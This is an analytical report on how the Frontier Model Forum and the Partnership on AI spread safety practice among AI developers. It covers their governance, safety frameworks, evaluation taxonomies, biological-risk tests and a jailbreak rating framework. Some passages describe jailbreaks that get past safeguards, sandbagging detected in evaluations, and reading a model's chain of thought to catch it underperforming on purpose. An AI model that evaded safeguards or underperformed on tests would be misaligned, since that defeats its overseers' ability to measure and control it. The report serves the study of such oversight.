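# The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI as Channels for Shared Safety Practice

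## What the two organisations are, who governs them and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI are non-profit organisations through which companies that build artificial intelligence develop shared ideas about how to do so safely. The Forum's members are six of the largest AI developers, and it focuses on the most serious dangers of the most capable models. The Partnership is older and includes broadcasters, charities, universities and campaign groups as well as technology companies. It works on issues ranging from workers' rights to faked video. Both organisations publish definitions, guidance and recommended practices, but neither can make developers follow them. It remains an open question whether developers do so anyway, and whether they would have done the same if neither organisation existed.

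Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, its tenth-anniversary history, the purpose was to ensure that AI development "advances positive outcomes for people and society". Its first working groups, in 2018, covered fairness, safety-critical AI, labour and AI's wider social effects. In 2023 it published guidance on deploying foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses.

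Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a trade organisation that would try to craft regulations and policies for AI, and as one of several moves towards self-regulation. Earlier that month, the White House had announced a voluntary agreement on safeguards with those four companies as well as Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. To join, both had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building towards them, and that they had a record of putting safety measures into development. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time.

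The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates. The first is to identify best practices for frontier AI safety and security and support the development of standards. The second is to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, which the Forum does largely through grants from the AI Safety Fund. The third is to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale threats to public safety, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It does not focus on the effects of AI on jobs and on trust in the media, which take up much of the Partnership's time.

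| | The Forum | The Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (2023) | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft (2016) |
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More than 140 organisations in 17 countries |
| Admission rules | Frontier capability, a safety record, and a promise to take part and to pay for at least three years | Open to companies, charities, universities and public bodies; no frontier-capability test |
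| Board | Representatives of the member companies | Directors from companies and from outside them; the chair works at Apple |
| Income | Member fees; operating revenue of $2 million in FY2024 and $3 million in FY2025 | Donations: 53% corporate, 47% philanthropic (2025 annual report) |
| Staff | Executive director Chris Meserole, with a budget for only a small team | Chief executive Rebecca Finlay, with research and policy staff |
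| Main outputs | Issue briefs, technical reports, a private channel for threat information | Guidance on foundation models and synthetic media, reports on AI agents, a database of AI incidents |
| Powers over members | Control of entry; no monitoring or expulsion in the membership criteria | None of enforcement; companies report on their practice voluntarily |

### The Forum's entry test, board and fees

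Under US tax law, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a category for business leagues and chambers of commerce that advance their members' common interests. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity and must serve a public purpose. Business leagues may lobby freely, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its executive director largely kept to that policy when he appeared before a US House subcommittee in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said he would not advocate specific policy measures. He also advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and said that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share. This was mild by the standards of lobbying, but it was still policy advice from a body funded by AI companies.

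To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must meet the three criteria in the Forum's *Membership*. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety. And it must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to supporting its safety work financially for at least three years.

The Forum defines "frontier" broadly in its capability criterion to bring in more companies with something to contribute. A model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, either on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by many months and still qualify. Even so, the membership has not grown since Amazon and Meta joined, and Meserole named the same six firms in his June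 2026 testimony.

The safety criterion also requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The applicant must give evidence that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life and that these reviews can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. The condition about delaying deployments is the most demanding on paper, but a company can meet it with a review process that has never delayed one. Companies supply all this evidence when they apply. The criteria include no later inspection and no procedure for removing a member whose safety practices have worsened, so membership is better evidence of what a company could show when it joined than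 of what it does now.

Each member has one seat on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists these directors:

- Nicole Foster, director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML
- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic
- Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance at Meta
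- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft
- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI

Most of these are policy jobs, so the directors work more closely with governments and the press than with the engineers who train and test the models. Specialists take part at lower levels. The biology working group, for instance, includes biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. But after the board endorses a practice, it still has to reach the engineers in each company before it affects a model.

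The member companies alone oversee the Frontier Model Forum, though outside experts can contribute to its briefs. In 2024 the Forum promised in an earlier version of *Our mission* that a global advisory board, with leaders from across the AI field, would inform its work. The version online in September 2026 does not mention an advisory board, and neither does the annual report.

The money also comes from the members. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If six companies had shared the larger sum equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is negligible for firms of this size. Programmes took 55% of spending in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and administration took most of the rest. This budget covers convening people and writing up what they agree on, but it cannot pay for independent testing of the members' models on any scale.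 The members' own employees supply much of the expertise. Because the fee is so small, it is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes the work. Its specialists' time is probably a larger contribution, but the accounts do not include it.

### The Partnership's wider membership

The Partnership on AI said it had more than 140 partners in 17 countries when it announced ten new ones, including the Korea AI Safety Institute, the child-protection charity Thorn and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The full list in its 2025 annual report includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF, Mastercard and the parent group of IKEA stores. Partners plainly do not need to be frontier developers, since most do not build large models and many joined as critics, users or students of the technology.

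The developers on the Partnership on AI's partner list include Amazon, Apple, Google and its laboratory DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic is the only one of the Forum's six members that is not also in the Partnership. This overlap makes it harder to trace a practice to its source. If Microsoft adopts a new way of documenting its models, the idea could have reached it through either body, and often it will have started at Microsoft. xAI belongs to neither organisation, which makes its safety practices a useful comparison.

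Company employees hold some of the seats on the Partnership's board, including the chair. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, as chair. The two directors who joined that year were Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab. The Partnership also set up a standing council of outside researchers to advise on the rigour and independence of its work, and two new steering committees, one for Europe and one for businesses that use AI. Rebecca Finlay became chief executive in 2021 and still held the post in late September 2026, when GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026) included her views on international cooperation.

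According to the accounts published with the 2025 report, 79% of the Partnership's spending went on programmes, research and policy, 13% on governance and administration and 8% on fundraising. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropic donors 47%. The Partnership could lose any one company and carry on, whereas a Forum member that stopped paying would take a sixth of the seats and perhaps a sixth of the income with it. But a director thinking about the Partnership's budget would know that it could hardly manage without any corporate money.

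A Partnership document that has to satisfy a civil liberties group, a broadcaster and a cloud-computing company will have met more objections than a Forum brief, and it may have been softened as a result. The Partnership also works on more subjects. Its 2025 publications covered AI agent failures, workers, demographic data, media made with AI, corporate disclosure and the governance of foundation models, while the Forum focused almost entirely on a few extreme risks.

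Neither body is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can punish breaches. The usual example is FINRA, which can fine US brokers and bar them from the trade. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Partnership on AI does intend to press harder for evidence in its second decade. It has announced a public tracker, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will report what they are doing, and an annual assessment of whether those actions produce results. The Hub works by invitation, so a company with little to report can stay away.

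### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of the Forum's guidance concerns one kind of document, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous in a model, how the company tests for them and what it will do if they appear. (The Forum now says "frontier AI framework".)

Such a framework is a set of conditional promises. The company first names the serious harms it will plan for, usually CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and often the ability of a model to act or do AI research without human help. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level at which it will require more testing or stronger safeguards. In biology, the threshold commonly depends on uplift, which is how much better a person could carry out a harmful task with the model than with a search engine, textbooks and other available tools. The company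 then runs safety evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. If the model is below the threshold, development continues. If it reaches the threshold, the company has to add protections, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model, or hold the model back.

The weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, commissions the tests, interprets the results and can amend the policy. Shared definitions matter because without them outsiders cannot tell whether two companies' thresholds mean the same thing, or whether one company would have failed a test that another passed.

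Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's earliest brief on the subject, *Components of Safety Frameworks*, is dated 8 November 2024 in the Forum's *Publications*. Because these three members had already published theirs, the Forum's claim in its annual report to "a key role in pioneering" the frameworks is hard to accept as it stands. The Forum could still spread the practice to members that lacked it and make the existing versions more alike. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, three months after the brief.

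That may be an effect of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments rather than of the Forum. The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. Sixteen companies signed initially. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, but they set a public deadline, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks just as it fell due. The Forum's brief on thresholds came out on 7 February 2025, days before the summit and too late to help an outside company that was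 starting from nothing. Members may have seen drafts earlier.

All six Forum members signed in Seoul. The other ten original signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. These ten made the same promise without belonging to the Forum, so comparing them with members gives a rough estimate of how much the Forum changed what developers would have done without it. If membership matters, members' frameworks should be earlier or more exact than those of the other signatories, or closer to the Forum's definitions. The comparison is far from perfect because Forum members are mostly richer, several had large safety teams before they joined, and anyone can read the public briefs. It is still better than looking at the members alone, where every change after 2023 can seem to be a result of the Forum.

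### Three readings and what each predicts

The most favourable view of the two bodies is that they spread substantive safety practices. Transmission means that a developer adopts a practice through one of them, perhaps because a brief defined it clearly, or because a working group introduced the developer's staff to people who already used it. If so, practice should change after guidance appears, and change most at companies that had no such practice before, since the guidance often records what leading companies were already doing. Transmission is easier to identify when a company adopts an unusual definition or a particular sequence of tests, which is hard to explain as coincidence, than when it makes a general promise to "evaluate risks", which could have come from anywhere.

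Sceptics think companies join these organisations for cover. In their view, companies lend their names to principles and supply a quotation for the announcement, which reassures governments and journalists, but build and release models as before. If the sceptics are right, members will endorse practices without changing their own, guidance will be loose enough for every member to comply on the day it is published, and members that ignore it will face no consequences. Uptake, meaning a developer's actual use of a recommended practice, would be evidence against this view. A new policy document is weak evidence of uptake because it is easy to produce. An additional test, a stronger safeguard or a delayed release is stronger evidence because it burdens the company and is harder to explain as public relations.

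Another possibility is that the two bodies mainly serve their largest members. If so, their rules would fit what the biggest firms already do and burden everyone else. Signs of this would include evaluations that only a company with its own biosecurity specialists could run, thresholds that leave the members' current products unaffected, and useful information that circulates only among members. This suspicion applies more to the Forum than to the Partnership, because six large developers control and fund the Forum and set its entry conditions. The Partnership has outsiders on its board and in its drafting groups, but a start-up with twenty employees may find guidance from civil society just as expensive to follow.

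Evidence for one of these readings does not always count against the others. Transmission and cover conflict only when applied to the same practice at the same company. A developer might seriously adopt a biological test from the Forum but otherwise use its membership for show. Service to the largest is compatible with either reading. For example, a security practice could pass from Google to Meta and reduce a real danger, even if no small developer could afford it.

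## How the Forum's working groups produce shared definitions of safety evaluations

Any safety practice that passes from one Forum member to another most likely does so through a workstream, a standing programme that brings together specialists on one subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists four: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks. AI-Cyber deals with attacks that people might carry out with a model's help, while AI Security deals with protecting models from theft and tampering. The Frontier AI Frameworks workstream produces most of the general texts on safety evaluations.

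In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still had a separate workstream for safety evaluations. Combining evaluations and frameworks makes sense because the definitions of a test and the threshold it serves have to fit each other.

### From expert meetings to a published text

The material for the Frontier Model Forum's definitions comes mostly from specialists at its member companies. For *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, the Forum interviewed safety experts from these companies and held workshops with them. For *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published five months later, it combined its members' views with published research. Outside experts have a firmer role in the biology group, where they attend bi-monthly meetings, and the Forum credits outside researchers with input to its biological taxonomy.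 The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* lists academia, industry and government among its sources of advice.

The Forum publishes the results under its own name. It described one of its biology briefs as reflecting "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms", which probably describes most of them fairly. In the two evaluation briefs, it does not name the experts, explain how members settle disagreements or record any dissent. Outsiders can read the agreed text but not the drafts, and they cannot find out which company asked for or objected to a sentence.

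Reviewers check the text before publication. On cyber risk, the Forum promises "rigorous expert review and careful deliberation" because of information hazards, meaning harm that could follow from publishing true information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* contains a similar promise of careful review. Such review is reasonable, since a detailed account of a test for weapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon. But when a passage is vague, readers cannot tell whether a reviewer removed a dangerous detail or the members failed to agree.

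By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, but the list includes no second edition of any of them. The Forum tends to revise by publishing something new on a related subject. In its December 2024 taxonomy, for example, it said that briefs on topics such as the depth and frequency of testing would follow soon. No brief with such a title appeared, but the Forum discussed the timing of tests in an April 2025 technical report.

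Members may well learn more from the Forum's meetings than from its published briefs. If an engineer at Amazon learned from a counterpart at Google how to keep test questions out of a model's training data, practice would change, but no published text would record it. The briefs can also overstate how much members learn from each other, since six companies can easily agree on a description of what they all already do.

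### The 2024 briefs and the taxonomy of evaluations

The Forum did most of its groundwork on definitions in 2024, with the July brief on best practices, a November brief on the components of frontier safety frameworks and the December taxonomy. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives its current list of components, which runs from identifying risks to adding safeguards and includes risk governance. The Forum presents this list as in line with the Seoul commitments, which its members had signed months before the November brief, so it is hard to credit the Forum with the overall structure.

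The taxonomy is more clearly the Forum's own contribution. The Forum wrote it because existing evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". For instance, two companies might both report a red-teaming exercise when one hired specialists to imitate a particular kind of attacker and the other ran a program that generated hostile prompts. The Forum sorts evaluations by method (how evaluators carry out the test) and by objective (what they want to learn from it). Some examples in this table are the Forum's own, and others are simple illustrations.

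| Type | What the evaluators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation (method) | Give models a standard set of tasks and score the answers, usually automatically, so that results are comparable over time and across models | Ask several models to repair the same faults in real software |
| Red-teaming exercise (method) | Imitate an attacker in a controlled setting and look for flaws | Have security specialists play criminals who want a model's help with a break-in |
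| Controlled trial (method) | Divide human participants into groups with and without access to a model | Give novices a laboratory task and let only half of them consult the model |
| Maximal capability evaluation (objective) | Look for the upper limit of a dangerous capability before adding safeguards | Give a model that rarely refuses requests a set of hacking exercises and the software tools to attempt them |
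| Safeguard evaluation, domain-agnostic (objective) | Look for general weaknesses in the finished protections | Check whether hostile prompts can defeat all the safeguards at once |
| Safeguard evaluation, domain-specific (objective) | Check the protections against one kind of misuse | Check whether a model still gives useful help with creating new pathogens |
| Uplift study (objective) | Measure how much a model improves people's performance of a harmful task | Compare a group using a model with a group using only web search on steps towards making a pathogen |

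An evaluation has both a method and an objective. A company might use a benchmark to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, and then use red-teaming to test whether its safeguards keep ordinary users from accessing that ability. Uplift studies are nearly always controlled trials.

The distinction between maximal capability and safeguard evaluations is the most useful part of the taxonomy. A company that tested only its finished product might conclude that a model lacked dangerous knowledge when it had only refused to answer. Anyone who got past the refusals or stole the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could still use that knowledge. The Forum therefore places maximal capability evaluations after the model has been trained to follow instructions, when it is usually most capable, and before the company adds safeguards. Evaluators can train the model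 further, refine their prompts and add software that lets it use tools.

The Forum wants each test to start from a specific threat, such as someone who abuses paid access to a model, or a thief who has the weights but lacks the data and computing power to retrain the model much, rather than an attacker with unlimited resources. This is reasonable, but it gives the company a good deal of discretion, since a test that assumes a weak attacker will tend to show less danger. Safeguard evaluations take place after the protections are in place, and the company should repeat them if it changes the data or the safeguards, trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

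If 30% of the people with a model complete a task in an uplift study and 20% of those without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. This is easy to calculate, but a reliable figure is hard to get. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 14 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 400 in each group, it would be about three points, but few organisations could recruit and supervise 800 people for a delicate experiment.

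The Forum defines safety evaluations as covering both capabilities and behaviours, but none of the objectives in its taxonomy is to find out whether a model tends to deceive its users or resist control. A company could run every type of test in the table and learn little about these tendencies.

### What the recommendations ask of members

One of the six recommendations in the Frontier Model Forum's July 2024 brief was to evaluate systems as well as models, a system being a model together with the filters and other protections around it. The Forum called this "essential" where a company has added such protections. The recommendation mostly records existing practice, though a developer new to the field could still learn from it. The Forum introduced the brief as an account of best practices across its member firms, and a company that sells access to a model through protective software has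 an obvious interest in testing the product as customers will use it.

The members seem to have found marginal risk harder. Marginal risk is the extra danger a system adds to what people can already do by other means. If a search engine will supply the same instructions for making an explosive, a model that repeats them adds little. The alternative is to measure absolute risk, or how dangerous the model's answers are in themselves. The Forum says evaluators "should consider" marginal risk "in many cases", but that absolute risk may suit others, such as harmful bias, and that the choice should depend on context. A company could satisfy this guidance by considering marginal risk and then rejecting it.

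The choice of baseline can change whether a company considers a model safe. Suppose a company measures its new model against web search and finds a worrying amount of uplift. If it used a competitor's released model as the baseline instead, the uplift might disappear, and the company could call the new model safe because a similar one was already available. In 2024, the Forum asked for open discussion of the right baseline among scientists and others. Eleven months of work clarified the disagreement, but the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) conceded that the baseline problem "remains an open question" and suggested that common practices across the industry might help.

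The recommendation on disclosure comes closest to introducing something new. Publishing a test in full helps outside experts check it, but it can also spread dangerous information, and future models may learn the answers from their training data. As a compromise, the Forum proposed publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest hidden. Machine-learning researchers had long used hidden test questions, but a company that had kept all its tests for dangerous capabilities private would have had to start publishing some. The Forum called the compromise only "a promising way" to balance the concerns and did not say that companies "should" adopt it. This was the weakest wording in its recommendations, for the proposal that might have been the most burdensome for members.

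### The technical reports of 2025

In April 2025 the Forum began a series of technical reports on how developers can put frontier safety frameworks into practice after publishing them. It counted 12 major developers with published frameworks when it introduced the series, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. That was twice the Forum's membership, so developers could write a framework without joining.

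The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) came first and covers procedure in the most detail. It describes three approaches to deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability. In one, relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release without safeguards, the developer can treat it as acceptable too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can treat it as acceptable with the same safeguards.

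Where such a comparison is inconclusive, the developer may use a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify an obstacle that would stop most people from causing severe harm, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and the developer tests whether the model removes it. Developers commonly compare a novice using the model with a specialist who has a doctorate. If the novice still performs well below the specialist, the developer can take this as evidence that the obstacle remains.

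If the model gets past every obstacle the experts can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move to a threat simulation assessment. In this assessment, testers act out a large part of a harmful scenario under safe conditions, with and without the model, and measure the difference. It is the most expensive approach but depends less on guesses about which step matters most. It can also help a developer judge whether proposed safeguards are adequate. The Forum allows developers to combine the approaches or run them in parallel.

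The sequence saves money because most models never need the expensive tests, but it can miss gradual progress. The Forum accepts that modest improvements over an earlier model need not trigger a deeper assessment if the model is far from any threshold. A company that always compared its new model with its latest release could therefore approach a threshold in small steps. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to about 63%. Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that was thoroughly tested, or by deciding in advance how much improvement or time will trigger the next thorough test. The Forum mentions the second option, but only as something developers "may" do.

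Much of the advice on technique is specific enough for an engineer to use:

- check that a low score reflects a lack of ability, and not a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging
- keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for testing, because attackers may be able to get past the restrictions on the public version
- test a version very close to the one that will go on sale, since methods for inferring its abilities from earlier versions are "not yet reliable"
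- leave a margin for better prompting methods and tools that may appear after release
- treat a result as valid for a limited time only

The Forum also recognises problems that this advice does not solve. Companies score the same benchmark in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers usually test one model at a time, although an attacker could combine two models with different strengths.

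For tests of bottlenecks, the Forum points to documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published about their own evaluations, along with research tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. Those three companies are the members that had frontier safety frameworks before the Forum wrote about such frameworks. None of the examples comes from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. If the report changed anything inside the Forum, it probably did so by spreading methods from the three more experienced laboratories to the other three members. The Forum says that its references to developer practice are primarily to its own members, so the report largely records what some members did and may be new only to the others.

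The report's permissive wording makes it hard to use as a standard, because it contains few firm requirements that an outsider could show a member had failed to meet. The Forum begins the chapter on each approach by saying that developers "may adapt these approaches to their unique situations". It also says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". This flexibility is scientifically defensible, since evaluators were still learning how to measure dangerous capabilities and a fixed procedure might have tied companies to bad tests.

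The other three reports of 2025 cover the rest of the process. The June report on risks and thresholds explains which dangers a framework should address and the levels at which a company should act. A report on mitigations followed twelve days later. The last of the three, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes a two-stage process in which a company's own staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. An outside evaluator can support either stage by confirming the company's results, using an independent method or supplying expertise that the company lacks.

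The Forum recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", and in practice the company decides when they are appropriate. To join, a company must support third-party evaluations in general, but the report does not require members to commission one before releasing a particular model. A member could therefore invite no outsiders to test a new model, say that the circumstances were not appropriate, and still be consistent with the recommendation's wording.

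### Cyber risk, languages, reasoning and agents in 2026

In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum said that every member had published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The members therefore agree at a high level, but the Forum added that setting thresholds for these risks and testing models against them could still be difficult. The Forum uses the term "enabling capability threshold" for the level at which a system could enable serious harm if the company added no further safeguards. This definition helpfully separates what a model could do from what the company lets it do. A company can reasonably say that its model has reached the threshold and is still safe to release if it can show that the safeguards work.

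The other general texts of 2026 cover subjects that the early briefs had barely touched. In January the Forum published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and it is monitorable to the extent that a person or another program can detect bad behaviour by reading it. The Forum had warned in 2025 that developers might increasingly face capabilities that undermine the tests themselves. A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where an evaluator might catch it underperforming on purpose, so monitorability directly affects how far evaluations can be trusted. The brief also touches on models' tendencies, which the Forum's taxonomy had left out.

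A brief on agent security followed in June. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, so a mistake or an attack can lead directly to an action, unlike with chatbots. In July the Forum published a brief on multilingual evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks. It had warned in 2024 that small changes in a prompt's wording could produce very different results. Translation is a much larger change, and a company that tests only in English has little evidence of how well its safeguards work in Korean or Arabic. The titles of both briefs refer to "emerging" practices, a more modest term than the "best practices" of 2024.

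### The rating framework for cyber jailbreaks

The Forum came nearest to a measurement standard in late 2026, with a framework for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Some are of little practical use to an attacker, while others could give access to dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* warns that without a common method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems while delaying work on serious ones. The Forum had released Version 1.0 by 10 November 2026, when *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

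An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories and combines the scores into an overall rating. The categories closely resemble those in a draft Anthropic had already published. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on that draft on 3 July, about four months before the Forum's version came out.

| The Forum's category | Anthropic's earlier term | What the assessor has to judge |
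|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many different harmful tasks it works on |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to put it to use |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique |

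The draft shows how such a score can work, though the Forum's arithmetic may differ. Anthropic added the scores in the four categories to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain was zero, the assessor stopped there and gave the jailbreak the lowest level, however easy it was to find. Assessors could raise the calculated level if they thought it understated the danger, but they could not lower it, which is a sensible protection against a company downplaying a flaw in its own product.

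Anthropic's draft is good evidence that its ideas spread, at least into the Forum's shared text. The two texts have four nearly identical categories, which are unlikely to have arisen independently. Some of the resemblance may come from a common source, CVSS, which also separates the damage a flaw could do from how easy it is to exploit. Anthropic had also worked on its draft with industry partners, so the ideas were not necessarily all its own. Even so, Anthropic most likely brought the method to the Forum, and other members helped turn it into a joint one.

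Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied statements of support for the announcement. Meta did not, though this may not be significant. None of the five supporters promised to publish its ratings or to fix high-scoring jailbreaks within a set time.

The Forum plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks to see "whether different assessors reach similar ratings". This check matters more than the choice of categories, because if one expert calls a jailbreak minor and another calls it critical, the rating depends mainly on who did the scoring. A proper check would have several assessors score the same cases without conferring, then compare their scores. The raw agreement rate would not be enough, since two assessors who each randomly put 80% of cases in a low band and the rest in a high one would still agree 68% of the time.

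Assessors seem most likely to disagree about capability gain, because the score depends on what else an attacker could use. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Two careful assessors could therefore give different scores because they had different ideas of what was already available. The Forum left this baseline problem open in 2024 and 2025, and a numerical score does not remove it.

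The Forum also intends to check whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk. Assessors from six similar companies could agree with each other and all be wrong, for example by underestimating how quickly criminals share techniques. The Forum could reduce this risk by including assessors from outside the industry, who have no product to defend, and by comparing old ratings with what attackers later did. In its announcement, the Forum does not name the assessors or commit to publishing the results. If it published results showing high agreement among people from rival companies and independent laboratories, the framework would have a much stronger claim to be a standard than anything else the Forum has written on evaluations.

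Version 1.0 is open to public comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum, in consultation with its members, will decide which responses are relevant and include them in an updated version. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies, all Forum members, hope to launch a separate standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That body would be an obvious candidate to take over a scoring system of this kind.

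## Biological risk: shared definitions, thresholds and funded tests

The Forum has made more progress towards common terms in biology than in any other field. Between December 2024 and July 2026, it published five briefs on how AI could help someone make or use a biological weapon. They cover how to test for this danger, what to disclose about the tests, when to act on the results, which safeguards to add, and what changes when AI agents operate specialised biological software. The Forum also supported a fund that helped pay for a virology test, which developers have since used on their own models.

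### Sorting the tests

The Frontier Model Forum released its biological taxonomy in December 2024, the same month as its general one. Like the general taxonomy, it sorts tests by method, but its second dimension is domain, the kind of knowledge or ability a test measures. There are four domains. Scientific knowledge covers general facts and concepts in biology, while scientific reasoning covers research skills such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph. Hazardous biological knowledge is what a person would need for a particular step towards an attack, including the practical know-how to work out why a step has failed. Automated processes are steps that the model carries out itself. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six steps, from having the idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of an attack. It drew them partly from a similar five-step scheme in a report by OpenAI,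 a Forum member.

Under the Forum's taxonomy, a trial that Anthropic ran on Claude was a controlled study of hazardous biological knowledge at the acquisition step. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial assessed only written plans, so it could not show whether anyone would have managed the laboratory work. The groups were also too small to measure uplift reliably.

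The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, found no such trial at the other six developers it compared, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It was presumably counting only recent models, because the Forum's list of public biological tests includes controlled studies by Meta and OpenAI from 2024. Half of the list's 18 entries are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and none are from Amazon or Microsoft. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that Amazon and Microsoft had the most to learn from the other members.

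### Three tiers of disclosure

In March 2025 the Forum turned to what companies should reveal about these tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the participants' level of expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Companies should publish results on public benchmarks in full.
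- **Trusted networks:** fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results. These networks can include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. Only those who need this information to reduce the risk should have it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

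Under the Forum's guidelines, how widely a company shares 8 of the 18 kinds of information depends on the result. These 8 include the model's name and the main findings, which are normally public. A company that found a serious weakness could therefore withhold both and still follow the guidelines. It may share details more widely after fixing the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

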